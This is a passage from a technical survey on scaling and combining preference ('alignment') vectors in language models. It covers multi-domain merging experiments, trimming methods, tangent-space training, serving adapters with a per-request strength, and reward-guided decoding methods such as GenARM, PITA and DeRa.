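| One model, reinforcement learning on all eight combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
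| One model, trained to imitate good answers | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompting alone | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Unedited Tulu 7B | 44.0% | 42.4% |

Averaging did best when GPT-4 was the judge, but people preferred the model trained on all eight combinations. Against that model, the averaged models won 53% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and 44% of those judged by people. The human judgments deserve more weight because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data. Averaging was still competitive without any training on the combinations.

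Adding preferences also took less training with averaging. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, the number of combinations rose to 16. They trained two more models for averaging, but had to retrain the joint model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the averaged models in 59% of the comparisons that had a winner, but people did not evaluate this larger test.

### Different behaviour in different domains

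Shahriar and colleagues tried to set medical, financial and legal expertise independently. Each domain had three levels (expert, generic and avoidance), which gave 27 combinations. They added the three domain vectors to Mistral-7B at many different strengths and looked for settings where the desired level was dominant (the largest share, and above 33%) in every domain.

They found settings for 22 of the 27 combinations. The next table compares four of these combinations with joint training, which trains a separate model on data for each combination. Each cell lists the medical, financial and legal figures in that order.

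| Target | Strengths | Alignment vectors | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, avoid, expert | −1, −1, 0.6 | 46%, 42%, 78% | 100%, 99%, 98% |
| Avoid, expert, expert | −1, 0.8, 0.6 | 43%, 44%, 80% | 100%, 91%, 94% |
| Avoid, expert, avoid | −0.4, 0.4, −0.8 | 57%, 56%, 36% | 100%, 90%, 90% |
| Expert, avoid, expert | 0.2, −0.8, −0.2 | 88%, 44%, 87% | 99%, 100%, 97% |

The count of 22 makes the method look more reliable than it is. In the first row, avoidance is the most likely response to only 46% of medical questions, so a company that must not give medical advice could not use this model. The figures for expertise are higher in large part because the unedited model already favoured expert answers. In the second and third rows, financial expertise falls well below its original 81%.

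The spillover between single-domain vectors helps explain these results. If all three vectors affect the model's general tendency to answer fully or hold back, then asking for expertise in one field and avoidance in another resembles the a − b row in the two-weight example. The last row is harder to explain, because medical and legal expertise both rise above their original levels even though two of the strengths are negative and the third is small.

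Splitting the vectors into a shared part and three domain-specific parts would not make better models possible, because any mixture of those parts is also a mixture of the original vectors. Changing the training data would probably help more, for instance by adding legal and financial questions to the medical preference pairs and rewarding the model for answering them as before. Nobody has yet shown that this works for these vectors.

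### What the search costs

Shahriar and colleagues calculate that their search is 12 times faster than joint training. They tested 21 strengths per domain, which makes 21³ = 9,261 models. At about a minute each, this takes roughly 155 hours. Training 27 joint models for 72 hours each on an A100 GPU would take 1,944 hours.

The 155 hours don't include the three 72-hour training runs that produce the vectors. With them, the total is about 371 hours, so the method is roughly 5 times faster. The vectors save time only for someone who wants at least six combinations. For a single fixed combination, one 72-hour joint run is faster and much more accurate.

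A full grid also becomes impractical as the number of domains grows. With the same 21 strengths and one minute per model, searching four domains would take about 3,200 hours. Searching five would take about 68,000 hours, whereas training all 243 joint models would take about 17,500. Engineers could start with a coarser grid and refine it around the best settings. For three domains, using 11 strengths per domain would cut the first search to about 22 hours.

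### Strengthening helpfulness and harmlessness together

Liang and colleagues had an easier task because they wanted to strengthen both of their preferences. They added their contrastive vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness at λ = 1 and compared the result with four other methods:

- Reward Soup, their version of rewarded soups, averages two PPO-trained models equally.
- Safe-RLHF trains one model to maximise a helpfulness score while keeping a harm score below a limit.
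- BFPO, a variant of DPO, merges the two qualities into a single ranking.
- DPO-safe-first runs ordinary DPO on pairs that favour the more helpful answer if both are safe, and the more harmless one otherwise.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with refusals of harmless questions rated from 0 to 1 as before.

| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Refusals | Training hours |
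|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment vectors | 2.003 | 3.250 | 0.101 | 4 |
| Reward Soup | 1.814 | 5.573 | 0.189 | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF | 1.577 | 5.444 | 0.212 | 19 |
| BFPO | 0.739 | −1.594 | 0.065 | 1 |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.718 | −0.445 | 0.067 | 1 |

Here the alignment vectors and Reward Soup form the Pareto front. Reward Soup beats the remaining three methods on both scores. The vectors are also on the front for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, each time alongside one of the PPO methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, they make the model more helpful than the PPO methods do, with fewer needless refusals, but also less harmless.

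Volunteers then ranked answers from all the methods except DPO-safe-first, using about 50 questions for each quality. A method's win rate is the share of rival answers that its own answers outranked, so the average across methods is 50%.

| Method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% |
| Reward Soup | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| Safe-RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% |
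| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% |

The vectors' lead in helpfulness is large. The top three are close on harmlessness, and with so few questions, their order could easily change. GPT-4o also rated the vectors most helpful on all three base models, but by no more than 0.16 points on a 10-point scale. Liang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o gave higher scores to complete answers, while people cared more about whether the first sentences answered the question.

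These results do not show that adding vectors is better than averaging models. Reward Soup used PPO and gave each preference half strength, while Liang and colleagues used DPO, trained opposite models and added the vectors at full strength. The difference between PPO and DPO probably explains much of the gap in training time, and perhaps in refusals. Averaging the helpful and harmless DPO models would have been a cleaner comparison.

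To test whether they could control both preferences at once, the researchers scaled the two vectors by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in every combination, which gave 25 models. The scores for both preferences changed smoothly in the intended directions, with little conflict. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.396 in this model, so raising both preferences is easier than it would be with less similar vectors. A finer grid from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs, and strengthening one preference did not reliably improve the other. Scores on a test of common-sense knowledge did not fall much at moderate strengths.

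### Adding a third and fourth preference

Liang and colleagues also made vectors for counselling (emotionally supportive answers) and honesty (admitting uncertainty and the limits of the model's knowledge). They added these vectors to Llama-3.2-3B and scored each quality with a separate preference model, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
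|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same, plus counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same, plus honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, the model scores higher than the base model on every measure. But adding the counselling vector to the other three cuts the honesty score from 0.35 to −0.07 and the helpfulness score by more than half. Without the honesty vector, the counselling vector lowers honesty below the base model's level. This may be because supportive answers sound reassuring when honest ones would admit uncertainty, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

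Lowering the strength of the counselling vector might recover some of the honesty. The counselling score rises by more than 10 points when all four vectors are present, so it could drop somewhat and still show a gain. The table covers only fixed strengths, so it doesn't show whether this would work.

Liang and colleagues measured interference from the overlap between the strongest patterns in the vectors' weight matrices. It rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 1.08 or 1.16 with three, depending on the mixture, and 2.33 with four. They interpreted this as a drawback that grows as more preferences are combined. However, the number of pairs of vectors also rises, from one to three to six. Interference per pair stays between 0.36 and 0.41, so the total may have risen only because there were more pairs. The measure also predicts behaviour poorly. It is higher for the three-vector mixture with honesty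 than for the one with counselling, yet the honesty mixture scores better on helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Trimming the vectors and learning the strengths

TIES-Merging and DARE trim the vectors before engineers add them, so that they collide at fewer weights.

TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes small changes and resolves disagreements about sign before combining vectors. For example, suppose the vectors are u = (0.4, −0.3, 0.02) and w = (−0.2, −0.5, 0.03). The third entries are both small, so the method sets them to zero. The first entries have opposite signs, so it keeps the larger change, 0.4, and drops −0.2. The second entries have the same sign, so it averages them, and the merged vector is (0.4, −0.4, 0).

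1. Keep only the largest entries of each vector and set the rest to zero. Keeping two gives (0.4, −0.3, 0) and (−0.2, −0.5, 0).
2. For each weight, add the remaining entries and note the sign of the total. The first weight has a total of +0.2 and the second −0.8.
3. Average only the entries that have the same sign as the total. This gives (0.4, −0.4, 0), which the engineer then multiplies by a chosen strength.

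Plain averaging would give (0.1, −0.4, 0.025), which loses most of u's change to the first weight. TIES-Merging keeps that change by discarding w's change to the same weight.

DARE (Yu and colleagues, 2024) sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected value of every entry the same. If p = 0.9, an entry of 0.002 has a 10% chance of becoming 0.02. Two vectors treated this way with p = 0.9 overlap on only about 1% of the weights. But the random selection adds noise, which matters more when the original changes are large.

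TIES-Merging and DARE both address conflicts at individual weights. They are less suited to vectors that share a whole behaviour, such as holding back in every domain, because the weight differences they keep still carry that behaviour. Shahriar and colleagues leave trimming for future work, and Liang and colleagues do the same with methods that reduce interference, so it is unknown how much either method would improve their mixtures.

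Learning the strengths is a way to avoid a large grid search. The vectors stay fixed, and the λ values become the only numbers that training changes. If a loss ℓ measures how far the combined model is from the desired behaviour, the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂λᵢ = ∇ℓ · vᵢ

One backward pass computes ∇ℓ, and the dot product of ∇ℓ with each vector gives the slope of ℓ with respect to that vector's strength. The computation per step grows linearly with the number of preferences, whereas the number of points in a full grid grows exponentially.

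Choosing the loss is the hard part. AdaMerging, a well-known method of this type, chooses coefficients that make the model more certain about unlabelled inputs. This is a poor goal for preferences because a model can be certain and still be unhelpful. A weighted sum of reward scores would be more suitable, but somebody would still have to decide how much honesty to trade for a supportive tone. Liang and colleagues consider existing methods for optimising coefficients too computationally demanding or too fiddly for quick adjustments by users.

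### Training in the tangent space

Another option is to train vectors that are easier to add. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, replaces the network with its straight-line approximation around the base model during DPO:

f_linear(x) = f(x; θ_base) + J(x)v

Here f(x; θ_base) stands for the base model's logits. The Jacobian J(x) lists how fast each logit changes as each weight increases, and v is the vector that training adjusts. For a model with a billion weights, J(x) would be far too large to store, so the software calculates the product J(x)v directly. With two vectors, the logits become

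f(x; θ_base) + λ₁J(x)v₁ + λ₂J(x)v₂

There is no λ₁λ₂ term, so the contribution of one vector to the logits does not depend on the other.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 6,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and 6,000 for verbosity, where shorter answers counted as better. The table shows preference accuracy on test pairs as the strength of the brevity vector rises while that of the helpfulness vector stays at 1.

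| Brevity strength | Ordinary vectors, helpfulness | Ordinary vectors, brevity | Tangent vectors, helpfulness | Tangent vectors, brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 27.9% | 78.5% | 30.5% |
| 0.5 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 79.3% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 42.3% | 46.1% | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 44.6% | 77.3% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 44.9% | 43.7% | 73.9% | 41.9% |

With the helpfulness and brevity vectors both at full strength, helpfulness accuracy was 42% for ordinary vectors and 79% for tangent-space ones. Overlap is unlikely to have caused the ordinary vectors' drop in accuracy, because the two were nearly perpendicular in most layers. When their strengths added up to 1, as they do in a soup, helpfulness accuracy stayed at 71% or more, so soups may avoid some interference simply by limiting the size of the weight change.

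The brevity results are weak in every setting. No mixture reached the 50% that guessing would give, and the brevity vector alone reached only 39% with ordinary training and 40% in the tangent space. Tangent-space training protected helpfulness while brevity improved a little, but it did not combine two strong preferences.

The collapse also needs checking. Ordinary vectors scored 79% for helpfulness at strengths of 0.7 and 0.3, but only 45% at 1 and 0.3, a steep fall for such a small change. A reward model's scores for generated answers showed no similar drop until the brevity strength reached 2. Those scores are unreliable too, since the same ordinary helpfulness vector received about 31 in one sweep and 51 in another. The ordinary helpfulness vector also came from training with a learning rate five times as high, which may have made it harder to combine.

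Tangent-space training took about 3.5 hours per preference on one V100 GPU, compared with 2.5 hours for ordinary DPO. The published code also needs extra computation for every token it generates, because it keeps the base weights separate and adds J(x)v to the logits. Adding the trained vectors to the weights of the normal network would avoid this, but the network would no longer be exactly linear and the vectors could interfere again.

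## Serving a model with adjustable strength

Engineers can merge the scaled vector into the model's weights, which fixes the strength λ for everyone who uses that copy. They can also keep the vector separate from the base model as an adapter, a small update whose strength can vary from one request to the next.

### Merging the vector into the weights

Merging calculates θ_base + λv once and saves the result. Liang and colleagues note that merging takes seconds and doesn't need a GPU. The saved model has as many weights as the base model, so generating each token takes the same amount of compute. Song and Zheng make this point about merged models in general, and it also holds for a model with several preference vectors added.

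Merging takes more memory when users need different strengths at the same time, because each strength needs its own merged copy of the model. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes 14 GB, so five strengths take 70 GB. A full-size alignment vector takes another 14 GB, though it can stay on disk after the merge. *CaraServe* (2024), a study of adapter serving, rejects merging for services with many fine-tuned models because of this memory use.

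Separate copies also waste time. To generate a token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) measured a copying speed of 680 GB per second on an RTX A6000, a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. At that speed, reading 14 GB of weights takes about 21 milliseconds. Servers spread this time across users by batching, which means reading the weights once to produce one token for each of, say, 50 users. If half of those users need a different merged copy, the GPU has to read two sets of weights, and the same 50 tokens take about 42 milliseconds.

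Shahriar and colleagues write that users can change the level of expertise at inference time without additional cost. This is true of a single merged model, but their vectors came from full fine-tuning, so serving two users at different strengths would take two full copies of the model.

A server could instead merge the vector into the base and overwrite its weights whenever λ changes. Reading the base and the vector and writing the result moves 42 GB, which would take about 0.06 seconds on the same card. However, the base, vector and result would together fill 42 of its 48 GB, and every user of that GPU would get the new strength. NVIDIA recommends merging only when a deployment serves a single task. Merging also suits a service where each strength has enough traffic to keep its own GPUs busy, since it would need several copies of the model anyway.

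### Running the vector as an adapter

A LoRA adapter replaces the full change to a weight matrix W with the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then computes

y = Wx + λB(Ax)

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, then A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 16. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, which is 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. For a batch of requests, the server takes these steps:

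1. Compute Wx for all requests together.
2. Multiply each request's x by A, which gives 16 numbers.
3. Multiply those 16 numbers by the request's λ.
4. Multiply the result by B, which gives 4,096 numbers, and add them to Wx.

Only step 3 uses λ, so one request can set λ to 0.5 and another to −1 while both share step 1, which takes by far the most computation.

Adapters add little overhead only if their rank is low. The next table uses Walker and Baraniuk's figures for Llama-3.1-8B on the RTX A6000. The last column is the calculated time to read 16 different adapters for one token per user. The base model alone took 27 to 31 milliseconds per token.

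| Rank | Size of one adapter | Added time, 16 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 GB | 2.0 ms |
| 64 | 0.34 GB | 7.9 ms |
| 256 | 1.34 GB | 31.6 ms |

Engineers can also combine two adapters into one without loss. Placing λ₁B₁ and λ₂B₂ side by side, and stacking A₁ on top of A₂, gives an adapter that computes λ₁B₁A₁x + λ₂B₂A₂x. Its rank is the sum of the two ranks, so two rank-16 adapters make a rank-32 adapter. The same construction, with strengths of 1 and −1, turns adapters for opposite preferences into a contrastive alignment vector.

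### Choosing a strength for each request

The arithmetic allows a separate λ for every request, but the common serving programs don't fully support it. In vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the guide to a widely used open-source server, users select an adapter by name in each request, with no setting for its strength. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes a similar arrangement. Both servers can process requests for different adapters in one batch. SGLang's default limit is eight per batch, counting the unedited base model as one.

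llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on their own computers, lets an operator set an adapter's strength, or scale, when loading it, according to Debian's manual page for the llama.cpp server. A later change, *server : allow using LoRA adapters per-request*, lets each request list several adapters with a scale for each, such as 0.5 for one and 1.1 for another. But the server does not batch requests with different settings together, so users at different strengths lose the main speed advantage of adapters.

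With vLLM or SGLang, engineers can work around the missing setting by multiplying B by each strength they want to offer and saving each result under its own name, such as "expert-0.5" or "expert-1.0". Users could then choose from a fixed list of strengths, and the server would still process their requests together. Twenty copies of a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, one for each strength, would take about 1.7 GB.

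In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tests that also show how this workaround would affect serving speed. To simulate a service with 128 adapters, they loaded four trained adapters 32 times each under different names. The server treated every copy as a separate adapter, as it would treat four vectors at 32 strengths each. They used vLLM 0.30.0, released in September 2026, on H100 GPUs. The first two columns of figures show the median time to generate one token for each of 256 requests, and the last shows overall output in a separate test.

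| Model | 8 adapters | 128 adapters | Output with 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 ms | 48.8 ms | 2,790 tokens per second |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 ms | 80.0 ms | 1,650 tokens per second |

Much of the slowdown occurred because vLLM reserved enough GPU blocks for each adapter to handle all 256 requests, even if only two requests used it. When Li and colleagues matched the blocks to the number of requests using each adapter, throughput rose by a factor of 2.33 for the Llama model and 2.44 for Mistral, without skipping any of the adapters' computation. A server that accepted λ as a number with each request would avoid most of the problem, because all 32 strengths could share one copy of the adapter.

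*S-LoRA* (2023) served 2,000 adapters at once. With a small number of adapters, its throughput was up to four times that of vLLM at the time. *LoRA Land* (2024) served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users on a single A100 GPU. Merged copies would have needed about 350 GB. vLLM can now serve many adapters itself, and S-LoRA is no longer consistently faster. In the 128-adapter test, Li and colleagues' adapted version of S-LoRA produced 2,140 tokens per second with the Llama model, fewer than vLLM, and 2,210 with Mistral.

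Adapters of different ranks can slow each other down, because vLLM pads all of them with zeros to the largest rank the server allows. For one mix of adapters with ranks up to 256, Walker and Baraniuk estimate that padding raised the time spent reading adapters from 13.0 to 31.6 milliseconds per token. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reduces the slowdown by assigning adapters to GPUs according to rank and demand, and reports up to twice the throughput of earlier systems. Engineers who make their own preference adapters can avoid most of this slowdown by training them all at the same low rank.

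### Compressing a full-size vector

An alignment vector from full fine-tuning is not an adapter, so engineers have to compress it before a LoRA server can use it. They usually do this with low-rank filtering, which Altaf's measurements suggest can discard much of such an update. The amount discarded doesn't determine how much of the behaviour would disappear, because small parts of the update may matter much more than large ones.

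Walker and Baraniuk also tested compression on updates made with (IA)³, which rescales a layer's outputs, and OFT, which rotates its inputs. Like full fine-tuning, both can change a matrix in all its directions. They converted both kinds of update to rank-64 LoRA adapters in three ways. Plain compression minimises the error in the weights. The other two minimise the error in the layer's outputs on sample text, taken either from the task or from generic sources. The table shows the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

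| Update and task | Original accuracy | Plain | Fitted to the task | Fitted to generic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³, GSM8K | 59.8% | −18.6 | −0.8 | −19.6 |
| (IA)³, MNLI | 90.2% | −23.2 | +0.5 | −16.9 |
| OFT, GSM8K | 63.0% | −5.6 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| OFT, MNLI | 90.9% | −2.9 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

At the same rank, accuracy either stayed nearly the same or fell by 23 points, depending on the method used to choose what to keep. Fitting to the task required only 128 examples. For an alignment vector, the examples should probably include both prompts where the preference matters and ordinary ones, since users will send both. The updates tested were not preference updates, so the exact losses may differ for alignment vectors.

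Compression also limits the usable range of λ. If compressing the vector v introduces an error e, serving adds λ(v + e) to the model's weights, so doubling λ also doubles the error. A λ that worked with the full vector therefore needs to be tested again with the compressed one.

DeltaZip and BitDelta serve fully fine-tuned models by compressing their differences from the base model, which is also an approximation. A simpler option is to train the preference as a LoRA adapter from the start, as *Geometry of Values* did. The adapter needs no compression, and its developers can test exactly what they will serve.

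### Rounding and quantised weights

Merging the vector into bfloat16 weights can erase small changes. Suppose the vector adds 0.0002 to a weight near 0.02, where bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At λ = 0.25 the change is 0.00005, less than half the gap, so rounding removes it. At λ = 1 the change rounds to two gaps, or about 0.00024. A merged model can therefore respond unevenly to small changes in λ even if the exact calculation would be smooth. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has gaps one-eighth as wide for weights of this size.

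Rounding is also the reason to build every setting from a stored copy of the base model. If an engineer raised λ from 0 to 1 in four steps, saving the model in bfloat16 each time, this weight would never change, because rounding would erase every step. Lowering λ from 1 back to 0 in four steps would likewise leave the weight at its λ = 1 value, so the final model would differ from the original. Calculating θ_base + λv in 32-bit numbers and rounding once prevents these errors from accumulating. Using an adapter also prevents this, because the base weights never change.

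Quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, make merging harder. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If these are 0.01 apart, a change of 0.0002 will usually be lost to rounding. Engineers can merge the vector into the original weights and then quantise the result, but they have to repeat this for every strength. Alternatively, they can quantise only the base model and run a 16-bit adapter beside it. Either way, quantisation changes the base model slightly, so they should test λ on the quantised version.

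### Changing the strength during a conversation

A server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. If λ changes partway through, the model generates new tokens with the new weights but still uses keys and values computed with the old ones. The resulting answer may differ from what the model would produce at either strength.

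Li and colleagues studied an extreme case of this to save computation. They used an adapter while the model read the prompt, then switched it off for the answer and kept the cache, in effect lowering λ from 1 to 0. The last column shows how much of the adapter's accuracy gain remained.

| Model and task | No adapter | Adapter for prompt only | Adapter throughout | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
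| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 45.5% | 46.0% | 52.6% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, science questions | 38.0% | 52.6% | 90.0% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B, science questions | 74.0% | 85.9% | 92.9% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 10.5% | 48.0% | 54.3% | 86% |

These adapters taught tasks rather than preferences, but they show that the effect of a stale cache can be hard to predict. A user who turned down the strength mid-conversation might see almost the full change or hardly any. Switching partway through a response can also make the output worse. When Mistral wrote database queries, turning the adapter off after two tokens gave worse results than turning it off before the first. The adapter seems to have started queries in a way that the base model could not reliably complete.

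The reliable fix is to discard the cache and process the conversation again at the new strength, which delays the next answer. But the earlier answers stay in the text, so the model may continue in their style.

Many servers also reuse cached results between users whose prompts begin the same way. This is safe only if the weights are also the same. Modular's *LoRA adapters* tells operators of the company's MAX server to turn this feature off when they use adapters. vLLM can replace an adapter with new weights under the same name, so engineers who change λ that way should make sure no old cache remains or, more safely, give each strength its own name.

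### Who has access to the weights

Merging and adapters both require access to the base model's weights, and deriving a vector also requires the trained model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can use these methods with an open-weight model. They may not be able to scale the developer's own preference training, because many developers don't publish the checkpoint from before that training, but they can train a new preference into the published model and scale that.

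Customers of a closed model can only send and receive text, so they cannot add a vector to its weights. A fine-tuning service doesn't give them access to the weights if the provider keeps the resulting model. The provider would have to offer strength as a setting, and would decide which preferences customers could adjust and how far. It would probably prepare a few tested strengths in advance rather than load new adapters on demand. vLLM's developers warn that loading adapters on a running server is a security risk, and advise against it in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.

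## Compared with reward-guided decoding and logit mixing

Engineers can also adjust a preference without changing the model's weights, by changing how software picks tokens or whole answers. Reward-guided decoding uses a reward model to do this, and logit mixing uses a second language model. Both aim at the same ideal model as preference training, so each has a setting that works much like λ. They differ from alignment vectors mainly in what engineers have to train, how much computation each token takes and how much access to the model engineers need.

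### The shared target

For a single prompt, the objective of RLHF, average reward minus the KL penalty, rearranges into

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_base(y)] = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

π*(y) = π_base(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_base(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the last KL term is zero, which happens only when π equals the ideal model π*.

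Dividing the penalty β by λ raises the factor e^(r/β) to the power λ, giving e^(λr/β). If training at penalty β multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 2.7, training at β/2 multiplies them by 7.4, and training at 2β multiplies them by 1.6. Changing β is the standard way to change the strength of a preference, but each change requires a new training run.

Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, because Z sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ possible answers of ten tokens. The methods below instead approximate π* during generation.

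### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the base model generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. Engineers train only the reward model, and they can strengthen its effect by raising n.

With n samples, the returned answer outranks, on average, n/(n + 1) of the answers the base model could have written, which is 50% for one sample, 80% for 4, 94% for 16 and 98% for 64. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore helps less each time.

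The method can also only return an answer that appears among the base model's samples. If the base model refuses a dangerous request one time in 20, 16 samples will include at least one refusal 56% of the time. If it refuses one time in 1,000, they will include one only 1.6% of the time. An alignment vector doesn't have this limit, because it changes what the model tends to write.

Best-of-n is hard to beat for behaviour that the base model already shows fairly often. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) compared it with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Three judge models compared the answers that Hermes-3-8B, a fine-tuned Llama model, gave under each method with the answers people had preferred. Best-of-n won 85%, 79% and 72% of the comparisons, depending on the judge, and DPO won 87%, 79% and 76%.

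### Guiding each token

Applying the reward at every token avoids generating n full answers. But an ordinary reward model is trained on finished answers, and choosing the next token this way requires scoring an unfinished one.

Among early methods, ARGS scores the unfinished text with the ordinary reward model anyway. Controlled decoding trains an extra network, called a value function, to predict from the unfinished text how good the full answer will be. Transfer-Q has the model continue each of ten candidate tokens for 20 tokens and scores the results, which makes generation very slow.

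Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, built a reward model that scores single tokens from the start. It is itself a language model, with next-token probabilities π_r, and the reward of an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

They train it on ordinary preference pairs with the loss

−log σ(β_r log π_r(preferred) − β_r log π_r(rejected))

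where β_r is a fixed training setting. This is the DPO loss without the comparison with the base model. Because the reward is a sum over tokens, training on whole answers also gives each token a reward. During generation, both models process the text, and the software picks the next token using

π(next token) ∝ π_base(next token) · π_r(next token)^(1/β)

The exponent 1/β sets how strongly the reward model affects the combined probability. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 40%, while the reward model gives them 20% and 80%. The combined probability of "Sorry" is 57% when 1/β is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 91% when it is 2.

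Xu and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can represent any ordinary reward function, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the ideal model. The proof covers whole answers, but choosing one token at a time is still an approximation.

In a test of the method, GPT-4 compared answers from a guided, instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B with those from a DPO-trained version of the model on 300 HH-RLHF prompts. The last column shows the time to generate 128 tokens on an RTX A6000 with a 7-billion-weight reward model. CARDS, another earlier method, generates and scores short segments of text.

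| Method | Preferred to DPO | DPO preferred | Time for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24% | 71% | 7.7 s |
| Transfer-Q | 31% | 64% | 130.5 s |
| CARDS | 38% | 54% | 87.1 s |
| GenARM | 48% | 45% | 7.3 s |

GenARM is clearly better than the earlier methods, but it leads DPO by about nine prompts, so the two are best treated as equal. The comparison also tested the DPO model only at its trained strength, although ExPO improved all twelve of its models by extrapolating past that point, without adding computation per token.

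GenARM can combine two models of different sizes as long as they share a vocabulary, whereas an alignment vector fits only one architecture. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight reward model from the Tülu 2 family and used it to guide the 70-billion-weight Tülu 2. This recovered more than 70% of the improvement that training the large model with DPO would have brought. The small model adds only about a tenth to the number of weights in use. GenARM also beat best-of-16 at all three sizes tested, with the base model generating one answer instead of 16.

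### Guidance without a separate reward model

Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, train a small guide directly on comparisons between answers. Training repeats these steps:

1. The guided model writes part of an answer and stops at a random point.
2. The base model finishes the text by always taking the most likely token, which gives a reference answer. It also samples several other endings.
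3. A judge decides which of the sampled endings are better than the reference.
4. The guide learns to predict p, the probability that the base model's ending will beat the reference, for a given unfinished text and next token.

During generation, the guide gives each candidate token a score p, and the software multiplies the token's base probability by (p/(1 − p))^(1/η), where η corresponds to β. A token with p = 0.6 gets a factor of 1.5 when η = 1 and 2.25 when η = 0.5, while a token with p = 0.5 gets a factor of 1. Using a single predicted probability simplifies the exact formula, which averages over all possible endings.

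With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model, PITA raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 69.1% to 77.1%. A related method, Q#, reached 78.4% when it could check whether answers were correct, but only 67.2%, worse than no guidance, when it used a reward model learned from preferences. Bobbili and colleagues conclude that learned reward models are fragile. However, PITA moved the model's outputs much further from the base, with a KL divergence of 6.15, compared with 2.65 for Q#. When the models answered each question eight times and took a majority vote, PITA scored only slightly higher than the base, 86.2% to 85.8%.

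PITA's guide is closer to a reward model than the term "reward-free" suggests. In the usual formula for preferences, if p is the probability that one answer is preferred to another, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) is the difference between the two answers' rewards. PITA differs from ordinary reward modeling mainly in its training data, because it collects new comparisons from unfinished answers as the guide improves.

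In one test, small GPT-2 models had to find the right path through a simple branching graph, after pretraining had taught them to guess the first step. With five branches, the base model was right 20% of the time. DPO lowered this to 0%, while controlled decoding reached 98.6% and PITA 99.7%. An alignment vector made from that DPO model would contain no useful change to strengthen.

*PALC* (Lee and In, 2026) also does without a second language model. A small network uses the base model's hidden states to compute a correction to every token's logit, and a single scaling factor sets the correction's strength. Lee and In report better alignment than most methods of this kind, at close to the base model's normal speed. Unlike GenARM, PALC needs access to the model's internal activations.

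### Mixing the logits of two models

Engineers who already have an aligned model do not need a separate reward, because the relation behind DPO, e^(r/β) = Z · π_aligned/π_base, recovers it from the two models' probabilities. Raising this factor to the power λ gives the model that training at penalty β/λ would produce:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_base(y) · (π_aligned(y)/π_base(y))^λ = π_base(y)^(1−λ) · π_aligned(y)^λ

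Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, turn this into a method called DeRa. At each step, the software runs both models on the same text and mixes their logits h:

π(next token) = softmax[(1 − λ)h_base + λh_aligned]

Suppose there are two possible tokens, with base logits of (0, 0) and aligned logits of (1, 0).

| λ | Mixed logits | Probability of the first token | Matching penalty |
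|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 50% | Infinite |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 62% | 2β |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 73% | β |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 88% | β/2 |

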